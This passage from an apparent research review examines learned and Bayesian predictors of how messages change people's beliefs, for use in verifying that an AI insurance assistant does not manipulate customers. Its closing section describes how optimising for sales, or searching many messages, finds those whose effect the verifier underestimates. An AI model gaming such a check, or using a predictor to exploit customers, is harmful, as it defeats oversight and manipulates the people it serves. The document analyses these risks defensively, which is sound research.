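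In *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, Hoq and Weninger (2026) similarly found that language models reproduced the direction of several effects in an experiment on how accurate people judge information to be. The size of the effects varied from model to model.

*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) tests most directly whether models that predict responses accurately also predict treatment effects accurately. It uses a randomized experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries saw one of 11 messages or exercises about climate change, or none. Three small language models received each participant's profile and predicted their belief in climate change, their support for climate policies, and how many trees they would get planted by working on a task. All outcomes ran from 0 to 100.

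On average, the language models' predictions of individual responses were off by 24.3 to 26.1 points, and those of two linear regressions were off by 23.0 and 23.7. For treatment effects, the language models were off by 8.7 to 9.4 points and the regressions by 4.3 to 4.4. The regressions had an advantage because Li and Ji had fitted them to human responses, but comparing only the errors on individual responses would have made the two approaches look nearly equal.

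Choosing a prompt by how accurately it predicted responses made predictions of effects less accurate. Li and Ji tried prompts on the control group, as a researcher without experimental results would have to do. Adding the answers of six similar people gave all three models their lowest error on responses, but it increased the error on effects in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For one model's predictions about tree planting, the error on effects rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. A prompt that told the models to reason from values to beliefs to behaviour did not reliably improve predictions of responses, but it cut the overall error on effects to between 5.4 and 5.8 points. Across countries, the two kinds of error correlated at only 0.10.

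Predictions about belief were more reliable than predictions about action. When Li and Ji rewrote a message about scientific consensus so that it argued the opposite, its predicted effect on belief fell by 4.5 points, as it should. For tree planting, removing the persuasive content raised the predicted effect by 3.5 points, and reversing it lowered the predicted effect by 1.3. The models also overestimated the correlation between belief and action, which was 0.11 in people and between 0.39 and 0.75 in the simulated data, depending on the prompt. A verifier using such a predictor could miss a message like "this offer ends tonight", which might make customers buy without changing what they believe about the plan.

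Li and Ji studied only climate messages and used lightweight models without fine-tuning, so a stronger or specially trained predictor may do better. Socrates, the model trained on 210 social science experiments, is a good candidate. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* reports a 36% improvement in how closely Socrates's predictions match the distribution of human answers on unseen studies. However, this is an improvement in predicting responses, and Li and Ji's results give no reason to assume that it carries over to predicting effects.

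### Simulated persuasion

Survey experiments usually show everyone in a condition the same text. But an assistant that argues with a customer adapts its messages, so the predictor has to track the customer's belief from one message to the next.

*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) compared six language models with 391 people in the UK who gave their views on three topics before and after reading Reddit comments. When the models received a person's real starting view, five of the six had no systematic bias in either direction. When they had to generate the starting view themselves, all six failed. The models' simulated views also changed more often than people's views did, but by less, and the models could not rank the comments by how convincing people found them. A verifier needs a very similar ranking, because it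 has to identify which messages move people too far.

Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, tested 12 language models in a simulated social network. The models got the initial beliefs wrong and conformed to the views around them more than people do.

In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked people to report their belief after every message from GPT-5, which argued against their initial leaning. They grouped 84 of these conversations by how belief changed over time. One group had 44 people, who moved by 0.04 on average, and the other had 40, who moved by 0.44. The overall average of about 0.23 describes neither group. If ε were 0.30, that average would meet the specification even though the messages moved nearly half the people well past the limit.

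Moore and colleagues also built simulated people, each based on a Bayesian network, which is a set of claims whose probabilities depend on one another. A language model splits each message into arguments, the network adjusts its probabilities, and the language model writes a reply. This design is related to the Bayesian observer, but the simulated people are not ideal reasoners, because each responds more to some rhetorical styles than to others.

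On several tests, the hybrid appeared more human than an ordinary language model in the same role. A language model acting as judge gave the hybrid 81 out of 100 for human-likeness, compared with 80 for real people and 65 for the ordinary model. A persuader that only repeated "This proposition is true" changed the ordinary model's beliefs more than GPT-5's arguments did. In one case, repetition raised its belief from 0.03 to 0.92, while GPT-5's arguments left it at 0.03. Repetition changed the hybrid's beliefs less, as one would expect of people, though Moore and colleagues did not test the repetitive persuader on people.

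The two models' errors were much closer in the comparison with real belief changes. Starting from similar beliefs, the hybrid had an average error of 0.143 and the ordinary model 0.145. Moore and colleagues call this a pilot result, and it covers only one topic. Both errors would be too large for a verifier with ε = 0.20, because two errors of 0.14 can add up to 0.28.

### What people do with an AI's recommendation

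Much larger datasets exist for simpler messages. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) studied how people react to information when they do not know the data-generating process (DGP) behind it. They showed 377 people 160 photos of faces each. Participants stated the probability that the person in each photo was over 21, saw an AI's verdict of "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could then revise their answer. This produced 60,252 pairs of beliefs before and after a message.

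The AI gave the "over" verdict for 82.5% of the people who were over 21 and 30% of those who were not, a likelihood ratio of 2.75. Kovach and colleagues fitted three models of updating. With their estimates for the whole sample, the models work as follows after an "over" verdict, where p is the belief beforehand:

- Quasi-Bayesian: new odds = (old odds)^0.78 × 2.75^0.51 × e^0.14. Bayes' rule is the special case with both exponents equal to 1 and no last factor.
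- Contraction rule: new belief = 0.70p + 0.30 × 0.85. People move part of the way towards a fixed belief that represents the verdict.
- Inertial updating: if p is below 0.50, new belief = 0.44p + 0.56 × 0.50. Otherwise nothing changes, because the person already agrees with the verdict.

The table applies these formulas to a person who was nearly sure of the opposite (0.025) and to one who was undecided (0.45). The 0.025 is the average belief of participants who started at 0.10 or below. The 0.45 is the midpoint of the range from 0.40 to 0.50, so the second row is approximate.

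| Belief before | Bayes' rule | Quasi-Bayesian | Contraction | Inertial | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.53 |

In the first row, Bayes' rule predicts a shift of 0.04, but people shifted by 0.29. With ε at 0.10, a verifier who relied on the rule would wrongly approve the verdict. Augenblick and colleagues' results suggest that people should under-react at a ratio of 2.75, and the undecided participants did. Whether the Bayesian observer overstates or understates an effect therefore depends on the person's starting belief as well as the strength of the evidence.

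Relative to a baseline in which nobody changes their mind, the quasi-Bayesian model was 42% complete, and the other two were each 91% complete. A version of inertial updating with three parameters reached 95%, so a neural network given the same two inputs could improve on it only slightly. The ranking is less clear for individual participants. Kovach and colleagues found that the quasi-Bayesian model was the best of the three for 38% of them, a larger share than for either of the others.

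In 78.6% of cases, people did not change their answer at all. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, examined this kind of inertia in 7,200 trials with 240 people who used an AI for grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each trial, participants learned whether the AI had been right and stated how likely it was to be right in future. The Bayesian benchmark treats the initial belief p₀ as if it came from S earlier trials:

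new belief = (S × p₀ + successes) / (S + successes + failures)

With S at 10 and an initial belief of 0.70, one failure lowers the belief to 7/11, or 0.64.

On average, reported beliefs moved about half as far as this benchmark (a slope of 0.49). But 67.3% of the reports did not move at all, and the rest moved about as far as Bayes' rule requires (a slope of 0.95). If a message moves a third of its readers by 0.30 and leaves the rest alone, its average effect is 0.10. A predictor trained to output averages would give only the 0.10, which hides the larger shifts among the people the specification is supposed to protect.

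Biswas and colleagues also compared 18 models on 656 series of ten trials. A model in which the report never changes came out best most often, in 35.5% of the series. They then generated data from known models to test whether the comparison could identify them. It correctly identified the no-change model 60% of the time and others as little as 4% of the time, so ten trials are too few to say how a given person updates.

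A person's belief may also change without their report changing, because people round their answers and may ignore small shifts. If a customer adjusts a slider only after their belief has shifted by at least 0.05, and two messages each raise that belief by 0.04, the first message could appear to have no effect and the second an effect of 0.08.

### Knowing more about the individual

Although people differ so much, telling the predictor more about each person did almost nothing to improve its predictions on Psych-201. Binz and colleagues placed a short interview before each transcript, giving the participant's age, gender, nationality, education, and any diagnoses or questionnaire results. The benefit ranged from d = −0.02 to d = 0.02 and was negligible even in studies of development, where age clearly matters. The transcripts also contained participants' earlier responses, which may already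 have provided most of the useful information in the interview.

Digital twins are a more ambitious version, in which a language model is given a great deal of information about a particular person and answers as them. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) gave each twin its human counterpart's answers to more than 500 questions, then ran 19 new studies with 1,784 of these people and their twins. The paper has since appeared in Science Advances, and Science News covered it in *AI agents aren't ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026).

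The table gives averages over roughly 160 outcomes. Accuracy is 1 minus the average gap between the person's response and the twin's, where the gap is a share of the response scale.

| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation with the person |
|---|---|---|
| Over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| None (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.00 |

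Predictions can correlate better with people's answers without being more accurate. Suppose two people with similar demographics rate themselves 2 and 4 on a seven-point scale. A model that knows only their demographics may answer 3 for both, while their twins may answer 3 and 5. Both sets of predictions are off by one point on average, but only the twins' answers put the two people in the right order. Similarly, the 500 answers helped the model rank people, though weakly, without bringing its predictions closer to their actual answers.

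The twins also had trouble with unfamiliar experiments. They showed a strong default effect, the tendency to stick with a preselected option, in a well-known published design but failed to reproduce it in a new one. Peng and colleagues suspect that the models' training data included descriptions of the classic experiment. An assistant's messages are mostly new, so the result from the new design is the relevant one for a verifier. Twins built on Centaur did worse than those built on GPT-4.1, possibly because Centaur is based on an older language model. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) similarly concludes that, on personality questionnaires, a low average error often means only that the model has stayed close to the average person.

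Even weak predictions can reduce the number of participants an experiment needs. van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, study estimators that combine human data with model predictions. In the simplest case, researchers subtract the part of each response that the model could predict. A correlation of r between predictions and responses then reduces the number of participants needed by a fraction r². A correlation of 0.70 would reduce it by 49%, and the twins' correlation of 0.20 would reduce it by 4%. The experiment still has to include every message whose effect the researchers want to know.

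### Whether a change is warranted

Even with a perfect predictor of effects, researchers could not tell from its output which effects were manipulative. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) cites a finding that adversarial explanations can persuade people more than accurate ones. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026) cites work in which conversations with AI produced lasting reductions in people's belief in conspiracy theories. Moore and colleagues cite that work too, along with a study in which language models talked people into such theories. A predictor would rightly output a large effect in all these cases.

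Bayes' rule provides the missing standard for judging a change of belief. In the insurance example, the likelihood ratio of 3 warranted a belief of 0.56, so a customer whose belief rises to 0.80 overshoots by 0.24.

The difficulty is justifying the ratio of 3. Kovach and colleagues point out that when people haven't been told how a source produces its messages, there is no unique Bayesian answer, and almost any change of belief can be rational. The customer who goes from 0.30 to 0.80 is Bayesian if they think the message is 9.3 times as likely when the plan suits them as when it doesn't. The exceptions are beliefs of exactly 0 or 1, which Bayes' rule never changes.

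The standard therefore has to use the assistant's actual behaviour, which a developer can measure, instead of the customer's guess about it. If the assistant sends the message to 60% of customers whom the plan suits and 20% of the others, the likelihood ratio is 3. If it sends the message to everyone, the ratio is 1, and receiving the message warrants no change in belief. Any facts in the message need a similar assessment.

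Kovach and colleagues told half of their participants how often the AI was right for each age group, and these participants updated their beliefs much like the others. The accuracy rates alone would not have been enough for a strict Bayesian, because the AI and the participant had looked at the same photo, so the AI's verdict was not independent evidence. Similarly, a customer who has already taken their medical bills into account learns little from a message based on those bills.

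### Three rules and a true but unwelcome fact

A specification can handle legitimacy in several ways, and a useful test case is accurate information that ought to change someone's mind. Suppose a customer thinks a plan has a 0.70 probability of suiting them, and the assistant truthfully writes that the plan does not cover a drug they take. The evidence warrants lowering that probability to 0.10, and the customer lowers it to 0.15.

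The simplest rule limits a message's total effect, with ε set at 0.20. This message has an effect of 0.55, so the rule would block it and the assistant could not mention the exclusion. Raising ε to 0.55 would allow the message but also a great deal of manipulation. Exempting true statements would not work either, because someone can mislead a traveller by truthfully listing recent plane crashes.

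Another option replaces "no message" with a neutral message n, such as a standard summary of the plan's terms:

|h(x, m) − h(x, n)| ≤ ε

If the summary mentions the exclusion and would leave the customer at 0.18, the assistant's message passes with a difference of 0.03. If the summary omits the exclusion, the rule blocks the message again. On political questions, people may never agree on what a neutral summary is. The control group in Moore and colleagues' study discussed unrelated topics, such as whether dogs are better than cats. That comparison shows how conversation alone affects a belief, but a neutral message for this rule has to contain the relevant facts.

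The remaining option puts a Bayesian norm beside a learned description. Let B(x, m) be the belief the evidence warrants, and let d be 1 if the message raises the person's belief and −1 if it lowers it. The rule limits how far the person overshoots:

d × (h(x, m) − B(x, m)) ≤ ε

The customer who stops at 0.15 has not gone past 0.10, so the message passes. A limit on overshoot works better than a limit on distance from B. Suppose someone gives a conspiracy theory a probability of 0.95, the evidence warrants 0.20, and an accurate conversation brings them down to 0.70. A limit on distance could wrongly block that conversation because they are still 0.50 away from the warranted belief, even though the conversation moved them closer to it.

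The table compares the three rules on the true message and two manipulative ones, with ε set to 0.20. In one manipulative message, the assistant cites ten hand-picked customers to raise a belief from 0.30 to 0.55, although the evidence warrants no change and the neutral summary would cause none. In the other, it chats pleasantly with the customer who needs the drug and never mentions the exclusion, so the customer's belief stays at 0.70.

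| Message | Total effect | Difference from neutral | Overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|
| True statement about the drug | 0.55, blocked | 0.03, passes | −0.05, passes |
| Hand-picked customers | 0.25, blocked | 0.25, blocked | 0.25, blocked |
| Silence about the drug | 0, passes | 0.52, blocked | 0, passes |

Only the comparison with a neutral message detects the silence, because no other rule considers what the customer could have learned.

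The overshoot rule is less sensitive to the predictor's errors. The other two rules subtract one prediction from another, so errors of up to 0.05 count twice and leave a margin of 0.10. When the direction of the change is clear, the overshoot rule needs only the prediction with the message, which leaves a margin of 0.15. But any error in B reduces this margin. If the developer sets the ratio for a message to 3 when it should be 2, the warranted belief comes out at 0.56 instead of 0.46, and this error of 0.10 uses up most of the margin.

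## Distribution shift: accuracy on people, tasks and messages outside the training data

Distribution shift is a difference between the people, tasks or messages a predictor was trained on and those it is used on. A predictor that is off by 0.05 before a shift may be off by 0.30 after it. Most of the scores that favour learned predictors come from test data that closely resemble the training data, such as other participants in the same experiments or other gambles from the same generator. A verifier, however, needs to know the predictor's error on the messages an assistant actually sends to customers.

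### What can change in the insurance case

Four kinds of shift matter for the specification:

- New inputs: researchers trained f on messages about monthly prices, and the assistant starts writing about cancer cover. People respond as they always did, but f has no records of similar messages.
- New people: the records come from paid survey-takers in their thirties, and the customers are retired. If the context x described everything relevant about a person, this would be another case of new inputs. It never does, so the average response to the same text changes.
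- A changed relation between message and response: newspapers report that the insurer refuses many claims. The same customers read the same message as before, but their belief now rises from 0.30 to 0.33 instead of 0.45.
- Change caused by the AI itself: customers notice that the assistant tells everyone that people with similar bills save money, and they stop taking it seriously.

Researchers can prepare for new inputs and new people by collecting more records before launch, but not for changes that the assistant causes, because those happen only after launch.

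A shift can be just a change in how often familiar kinds of messages appear. Suppose f is wrong by 0.30 on messages about cancer and almost perfect on the rest. If 1% of the test messages are about cancer, they add 0.0009 to the mean squared error, which hardly anyone would notice. If half of the assistant's messages are about cancer, they add 0.045.

### Centaur on experiments outside its training data

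Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on experiments that differed increasingly from those in Psych-101. The table gives the scores in nats per response and includes the held-out participants for comparison.

| Test | What changed | Centaur | Llama | Hand-built model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out participants | Only the people | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Magic carpets | Cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
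| Maggie's farm | Number of options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | Subject | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

The magic-carpet experiment is the two-step task with carpets instead of spaceships. On the spaceship versions in Psych-101, Centaur scored 0.50 and the hand-built model 0.60, so changing the story did not change either model's score much.

Maggie's farm adds a third option to the horizon task. With its parameters still fitted to the horizon task, the hand-built model scored 0.98, not far from the 1.10 of random guessing. Refitting them would probably have helped, but a verifier can't refit a model to a new message, so the comparison without refitting is the right one for verification. However, Centaur's training data, Psych-101, contains games with two options and games with more than three, so a game with three was only a small shift for Centaur.

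The logical reasoning problems are based on the Law School Admission Test. Binz and colleagues deliberately kept studies of logical reasoning out of Psych-101, so there was no similar experiment to fit a hand-built model to. But Psych-101 does include a grammar test from the same study as these problems. According to Oh and Gobet, participants in the grammar test answer questions with five options and also type numerical assessments of themselves. If the logic test has the same format, part of Centaur's advantage over Llama may come from training on how people fill in such tests. The score of 1.65 would then combine both kinds of response, so it would not show how well Centaur predicts the answers alone.

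Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on six more experiments. It predicted people's behavior significantly better than Llama in five of them, including moral dilemmas and economic games, but not in a task that requires a long sequence of decisions. A smaller version of Centaur, built on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, did well on experiments close to the training data but was less reliable on those further from it.

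In a broader test on the new tasks in Psych-201, Binz and colleagues found that Centaur predicted people better than its base model did, by an average of d = 0.28 with a standard error of 0.10. The true average gain is probably between about 0.1 and 0.5, so fine-tuning on human responses does transfer to new tasks to some extent.

The transcripts in these tests normally include the participant's earlier responses, so the scores are weak evidence of how well Centaur predicts a customer's reaction to a first message.

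### Fourteen smaller models and one strong baseline

Oh and Gobet's results look much less encouraging. They tested their fourteen fine-tuned models on 18 Psych-201 experiments that were not in the training data. The table compares the results on these experiments with those on the familiar ones. The ranges and average gains cover the eight models they compared most closely.

| | Familiar experiments | New experiments |
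|---|---|---|
| Range of the eight fine-tuned models | 0.509 to 0.537 | 0.788 to 1.033 |
| Average gain over their own base models | 0.19 | about 0.10 |
| Best model without fine-tuning | 0.647 | 0.869 |
| Fine-tuned models that beat it | 14 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

The eight models predict familiar experiments almost equally well, but the gap between best and worst is nearly nine times as wide on new experiments, where model size matters again. After fine-tuning, a Qwen model predicts familiar experiments only 0.014 nats better than one a tenth its size, but new experiments 0.104 nats better.

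Centaur improves on new tasks, while eleven of fourteen similar models do worse than a model with no fine-tuning. These findings are compatible because they use different baselines. Binz and colleagues compared Centaur with its own base model. By that standard, all eight of Oh and Gobet's models also improved on the new experiments, by 0.08 to 0.12 nats on average. The "three of fourteen" result compares every model with the best base model in the study, Qwen3 with 14 billion parameters. A small model that gains 0.10 nats from fine-tuning still does worse than a large one that started 0.15 nats ahead. The three models that beat this baseline were the Qwen models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Centaur, which is not one of the fourteen, scored 0.82 and would also have beaten it.

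The findings are compatible. Fine-tuning on human responses helps with new tasks, but only about half as much as with familiar ones, and choosing a better base model can help as much as fine-tuning.

Some failures don't show in the averages, though. Fine-tuning worsened the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 0.28 to 0.63 on the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of a word's letters when the word may name a different colour. Centaur scored 0.46 on a version of the two-step task that shows four arrows as the possible responses, worse than the 0.26 scored by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model without fine-tuning. Centaur had trained on three other versions of this task and did well on a version with magic carpets, so it is hard to predict which changes will reduce accuracy.

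The result closest to an effect-based specification comes from two tasks in which people state the probability of an electric shock. Fine-tuning improved the Llama model with 8 billion parameters by 1.59 nats on the task in the training data and by 0.05 nats on the new one. Qwen with 14 billion parameters gained 0.94 and 0.20 nats, respectively. Much of what the models learned from the first task may have been how its participants write numbers, which does not help when the format changes.

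Transfer also fails in the other direction. The 14-billion-parameter version of Socrates, the model trained on social science experiments, had an average loss of 8.65 nats on Psych-101, compared with 0.87 for a Qwen model of the same size without fine-tuning. The typical probability it assigned to a person's actual response was below 0.0002. Oh and Gobet attribute such failures to Socrates having been trained to predict how answers are distributed across a population, whereas Psych-101 requires predicting one person's next choice. Unfamiliar response formats may also have contributed.

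These results fit the conclusion that the range of experiments is what limits such models. But Oh and Gobet did not measure the effect of a wider range, because each of their smaller training sets still included all 160 experiments.

### Predictions beyond the range of the records

A new task can still lie between familiar ones, as Maggie's farm does. Schlegelmilch and Dome (2026), in *Snake Oil or Panacea?*, distinguish interpolation, which is prediction within the range of the training data, from extrapolation beyond it. They illustrate this with an imaginary study of sleep loss. Suppose people score 90% on a test after normal sleep, 75% after moderate sleep loss and 60% after severe loss. A model that predicts from the most similar training cases, and was trained only on the two extremes, will predict a score between them for moderate loss and look accurate. If it was trained only on normal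 sleep and moderate loss, it will predict about 75% for severe loss, because moderate loss is the most similar case, whereas a theory that performance falls steadily with lost sleep predicts 60%.

Researchers usually test a predictor on cases held out at random. Nearly every held-out case closely resembles cases in the training data, so the test measures interpolation and cannot detect the failure on severe sleep loss.

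Schlegelmilch and Dome studied embedding-based regression, in which a language model turns a text into a long list of numbers and a regression predicts behaviour from them. One such model had predicted how severe people consider various diseases, with a correlation of 0.725. They point out that official descriptions may use milder words for worse diseases to avoid alarming patients, in which case the model might learn the writers' conventions instead of the readers' judgments. When they reanalysed several published datasets, predictions outside the training range were sometimes extremely inaccurate and sometimes reversed the true relationship. These results do not transfer directly to Centaur, whose choice predictions do not come from such a regression, but the criticism of random hold-outs applies to any predictor.

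Distribution shift is especially serious for manipulation. Schlegelmilch and Dome note that experiments often leave out extreme conditions for ethical reasons. For example, an ethics committee would not let researchers frighten sick pensioners into buying insurance to test how well the tactic works. The training records will therefore contain many mild messages and few of the strong ones that a specification exists to prevent. A predictor that relies on similarity will then underestimate the effect of the strong ones.

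Bowers and colleagues tested Centaur far outside the normal range of human performance. In a test of short-term memory, it recalled up to 256 digits, whereas people usually manage about seven, according to a news report quoted in ArnoldIT's *The Human Mind in Software It Is Alive* (2025). According to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*, Centaur's reaction times could be as short as one millisecond, while people need about a fifth of a second to react to anything.

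Yet Psych-101 includes a digit-span task, and Centaur predicts people in it far better than the hand-built model does (0.55 nats against 0.94). Short training sequences could explain both results. The digits are in the transcript, so a language model can copy them, and copying predicts responses well as long as most people remember most digits. Such records would not teach the model that people fail completely at 256 digits.

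The reaction-time results are similarly compatible. Binz and colleagues used nearly four million response times to show that people take longer when Centaur spreads its probabilities more evenly over the options. This is a statistical relation between Centaur's uncertainty and human speed within familiar experiments, so Centaur can still generate impossible response times when asked for them.

The failure on 256 digits matters in practice because assistants write long messages. Suppose an assistant mentions once, in the middle of a long text, that a plan excludes the drug a customer takes, and the customer has forgotten this by the end and still wants to buy the plan. A predictor with near-perfect recall would wrongly predict that the customer had lost confidence in the plan. The standard Bayesian observer would make the same mistake, since it also forgets nothing.

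In *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind. Others are skeptical*, O'Grady (2025) reported that several cognitive scientists doubted whether Centaur's results would generalize. One of them, Federico Adolfi, called 160 experiments "a grain of sand in the infinite pool of cognition".

### Whether theories transfer better

If networks fail outside their training data because they rely on similarity, a theory with the right structure should do better there. Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022) tested this in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, using datasets on the sure payment people consider as good as a lottery, from many groups of participants and sets of lotteries. They fitted economic models and general machine-learning algorithms to some of these datasets and measured the error on others. The algorithms predicted better when the training and test data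 came from the same dataset, but the economic models predicted better when they came from different ones.

This looks like the opposite of the result on Maggie's farm, where the hand-built model fell nearly to the level of guessing and Centaur did not. The likely reason is how much training each learned predictor had. Andrews and colleagues trained their algorithms on only a few sets of lotteries, whereas Centaur started from a language model and was trained on 160 experiments. Broad training can supply some of the general structure that a theory has built in and a narrowly trained algorithm lacks. Theories also lose accuracy in transfer. Prospect theory kept only 66% of its fitted completeness when Einsiedler took its parameters from earlier studies.

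Even a very large dataset can have peculiarities that a network learns as if they were facts about people. Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024) describe a case from choices13k in *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*. Some problems in the dataset include a dominated gamble, which is never better than the alternative and sometimes worse, so careful people should almost always reject it. Choices on these problems were closer to an even split in choices13k than in laboratory data, which suggests that the online participants chose more noisily.

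Thomas and colleagues then took a network trained on a laboratory study and added a model of this noise. The combined model predicted choices13k better than any other model not trained on that dataset. Much of the difference between the datasets therefore seems to come from how noisily people answered. The network that Peterson and colleagues trained on choices13k had learned this noise along with people's preferences.

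Noise of this kind is dangerous when predicting treatment effects because it makes them look smaller than they are. Suppose a message moves everyone who reads it by 0.25, but 30% of the survey-takers click through without reading. The average effect in the records is then 0.175, and if a predictor reproduces that average, the message will pass with ε at 0.20. Customers choosing their own health insurance probably read more carefully, and the message moves them by 0.25, which is above ε. A hand-built theory fitted to the same records would have the same error, unless it has a separate parameter for inattention that researchers can set to zero.

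The most direct comparisons of Bayesian and neural models under shift come from theory of mind, the ability to work out what others want and believe. *AGENT* (Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues, 2021) tests models on animations of simple figures that move around obstacles towards objects. Given a figure's earlier behaviour, a model rates how surprising its next action is. The Bayesian model assumes that the figure plans its route to get what it wants with little effort, and infers the figure's goals by Bayes' rule. The neural model, which learned from example animations, did well on the kinds of scene it had trained on and much worse on others, while the Bayesian model did well on both.

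As a comparison of technologies, this result is now mainly of historical interest, because the network was small and trained only on these animations. The animated figures also act efficiently, as the Bayesian model assumes, whereas insurance customers often don't. Later work has combined the two approaches. *MMToM-QA* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models can use video and text to answer questions about the goals and beliefs of people doing household tasks. The paper's hybrid method used language models to estimate how likely each action would be under a given goal and belief, then combined the estimates with Bayes' rule. The hybrid outperformed the large general-purpose models of the time, including GPT-4. Its language models provide broad knowledge that a hand-built likelihood lacks, while its Bayesian structure stays the same when the scene changes.

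### Narrow samples and short sessions

The experiments on new tasks also had new participants, so their results combine both kinds of shift. To isolate the effect of new people, researchers would have to keep the task the same and test on a different population from the one used in training, for example by training on people under 60 and testing on people over 60.

There is reason to expect accuracy to differ for people outside the training data. Binz and colleagues acknowledge that Psych-101 is strongly biased towards people from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic countries. Personal details hardly improved predictions on Psych-201, so a verifier can't assume that a predictor will adjust to a 78-year-old customer just because the context gives their age.

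The records are also short. Oh and Gobet count 4,183 tokens in the median Psych-101 session, roughly 3,000 words including the instructions, and 44,599 in the longest. Each participant appears in only one experiment, so the data include no one observed in two different situations or over a year of using the same assistant. If customers come to trust an assistant after twenty helpful answers, its twenty-first message may influence them far more than the same words would influence someone new to it. A predictor cannot learn the size of that difference from single laboratory sessions.

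Many of the experiments are also older than today's AI assistants. One of the weather prediction studies, which used tarot cards, dates from 2008, and the original horizon task, which used slot machines, dates from 2014. People have learned how to respond to advice from a machine since then, and they are still learning.

### Finding the error when a prior is wrong

A Bayesian observer model can also fail under distribution shift. Suppose researchers measured priors among young customers, who gave the plan a 0.05 probability of suiting them. With a likelihood ratio of 3, the model raises that probability to 0.14, an effect of 0.09, which is well within an ε of 0.20. The assistant then starts talking to older customers, whose prior is 0.30, and they move to 0.56. The effect is now 0.26, so the proof for young customers does not cover them, and nothing in the model's output would have revealed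 the problem.

However, it is easier to find and correct. The prior is a stated number with a clear meaning, so researchers can ask the new customers what they believe before the assistant sends anything. With 200 customers and a standard deviation of 0.25, researchers can estimate the average to within about 0.035.

A verifier can even do without the prior. If L is the likelihood ratio of a message that supports the claim, the largest shift it can cause in a Bayesian observer with any prior is

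(√L − 1) / (√L + 1)

For L = 3, the largest possible change in belief is 0.27, which occurs at a prior of 0.37. A message with a likelihood ratio of at most 2.25 never changes a Bayesian observer's belief by more than 0.20, whatever the customer's age or country. Because this limit holds for every prior, it covers a large class of shifts at once. We can't derive a similar guarantee for a network from its score on held-out data.

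People can still shift their judgments by more than the formula allows. In Kovach and colleagues' study of age judgments, the AI's verdict had a ratio of 2.75, for which the formula allows a shift of at most 0.25. Participants who had been almost certain of the opposite shifted by 0.29. If 2.75 is the right ratio, no prior can explain that shift, so the equation shows that the updating rule is the assumption to replace.

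Other mistakes in a Bayesian model are much harder to see. With the numbers 66 and 78, most of the error came from the assumed likelihoods, and Lake and colleagues found that error by comparing the model with people's answers. A likelihood for ordinary sentences would involve many more such assumptions, and a distribution shift could invalidate any of them without changing the priors.

A network has no single number for researchers to check. An output of 0.45 for a retired customer reading about cancer cover looks the same whether the training data contained thousands of similar records or none. Schlegelmilch and Dome propose a warning sign called the SD score, which measures how much a model's predictions for identical cases change when researchers train it under different conditions. If five versions trained on different parts of the data give between 0.43 and 0.47 for a familiar message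 but anywhere from 0.20 to 0.75 for an unfamiliar one, the verifier should not rely on any of them for the unfamiliar message.

Agreement among networks is weaker evidence of accuracy than disagreement is of error. Five networks trained on responses from survey-takers who skip the text will agree closely, but all will underestimate a message's effect on careful readers. To detect this error, researchers need to collect customers' responses to each new kind of message, from some who have read it and some who have not.

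## Optimization against the predictor

Distribution shift can happen by accident, but training can also cause it. If a developer rewards an assistant for sales and uses the predictor f to check its messages, those that f gets wrong will be overrepresented among the messages that sell well and pass the check, however rare they were in the test data.

### Gaming the predictor and exploiting people

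Gaming the predictor means producing outputs that it wrongly scores as harmless or desirable. For a specification that limits effects, the errors that matter are underestimates. If f predicts an effect of 0.10 for a message whose actual effect on customers is 0.40, a verifier with ε = 0.20 will approve the message.

The other danger is that even an accurate predictor helps its user find real human weaknesses. If f correctly outputs 0.40 for a message, a verifier blocks it. But a seller with the same predictor can score a million messages without showing any of them to a customer, then send the strongest.

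A more accurate predictor is harder to game but more useful for planning manipulation. Nobody could game a predictor that was right about every message, but it would also be the best possible tool for manipulating people. Safety therefore depends on who can run the predictor as well as on how accurate it is.

### How large an error a search can find

Suppose f's errors in predicted effects are independent from message to message and follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation σ of 0.02. If someone searches N messages for the one whose effect f underestimates most, the average size of that underestimate is at most

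σ × √(2 ln N)

The table gives the exact averages, which are a little lower. The last column subtracts them from an ε of 0.20.

| Messages searched | Average largest underestimate | Highest prediction that leaves room for it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.200 |
| 20 | 0.037 | 0.163 |
| 1,000 | 0.065 | 0.135 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.097 | 0.103 |

Searching a million messages instead of 1,000 makes the largest underestimate only 50% larger. But the largest underestimate often exceeds its average, so a careful verifier would need a wider margin than the table suggests.

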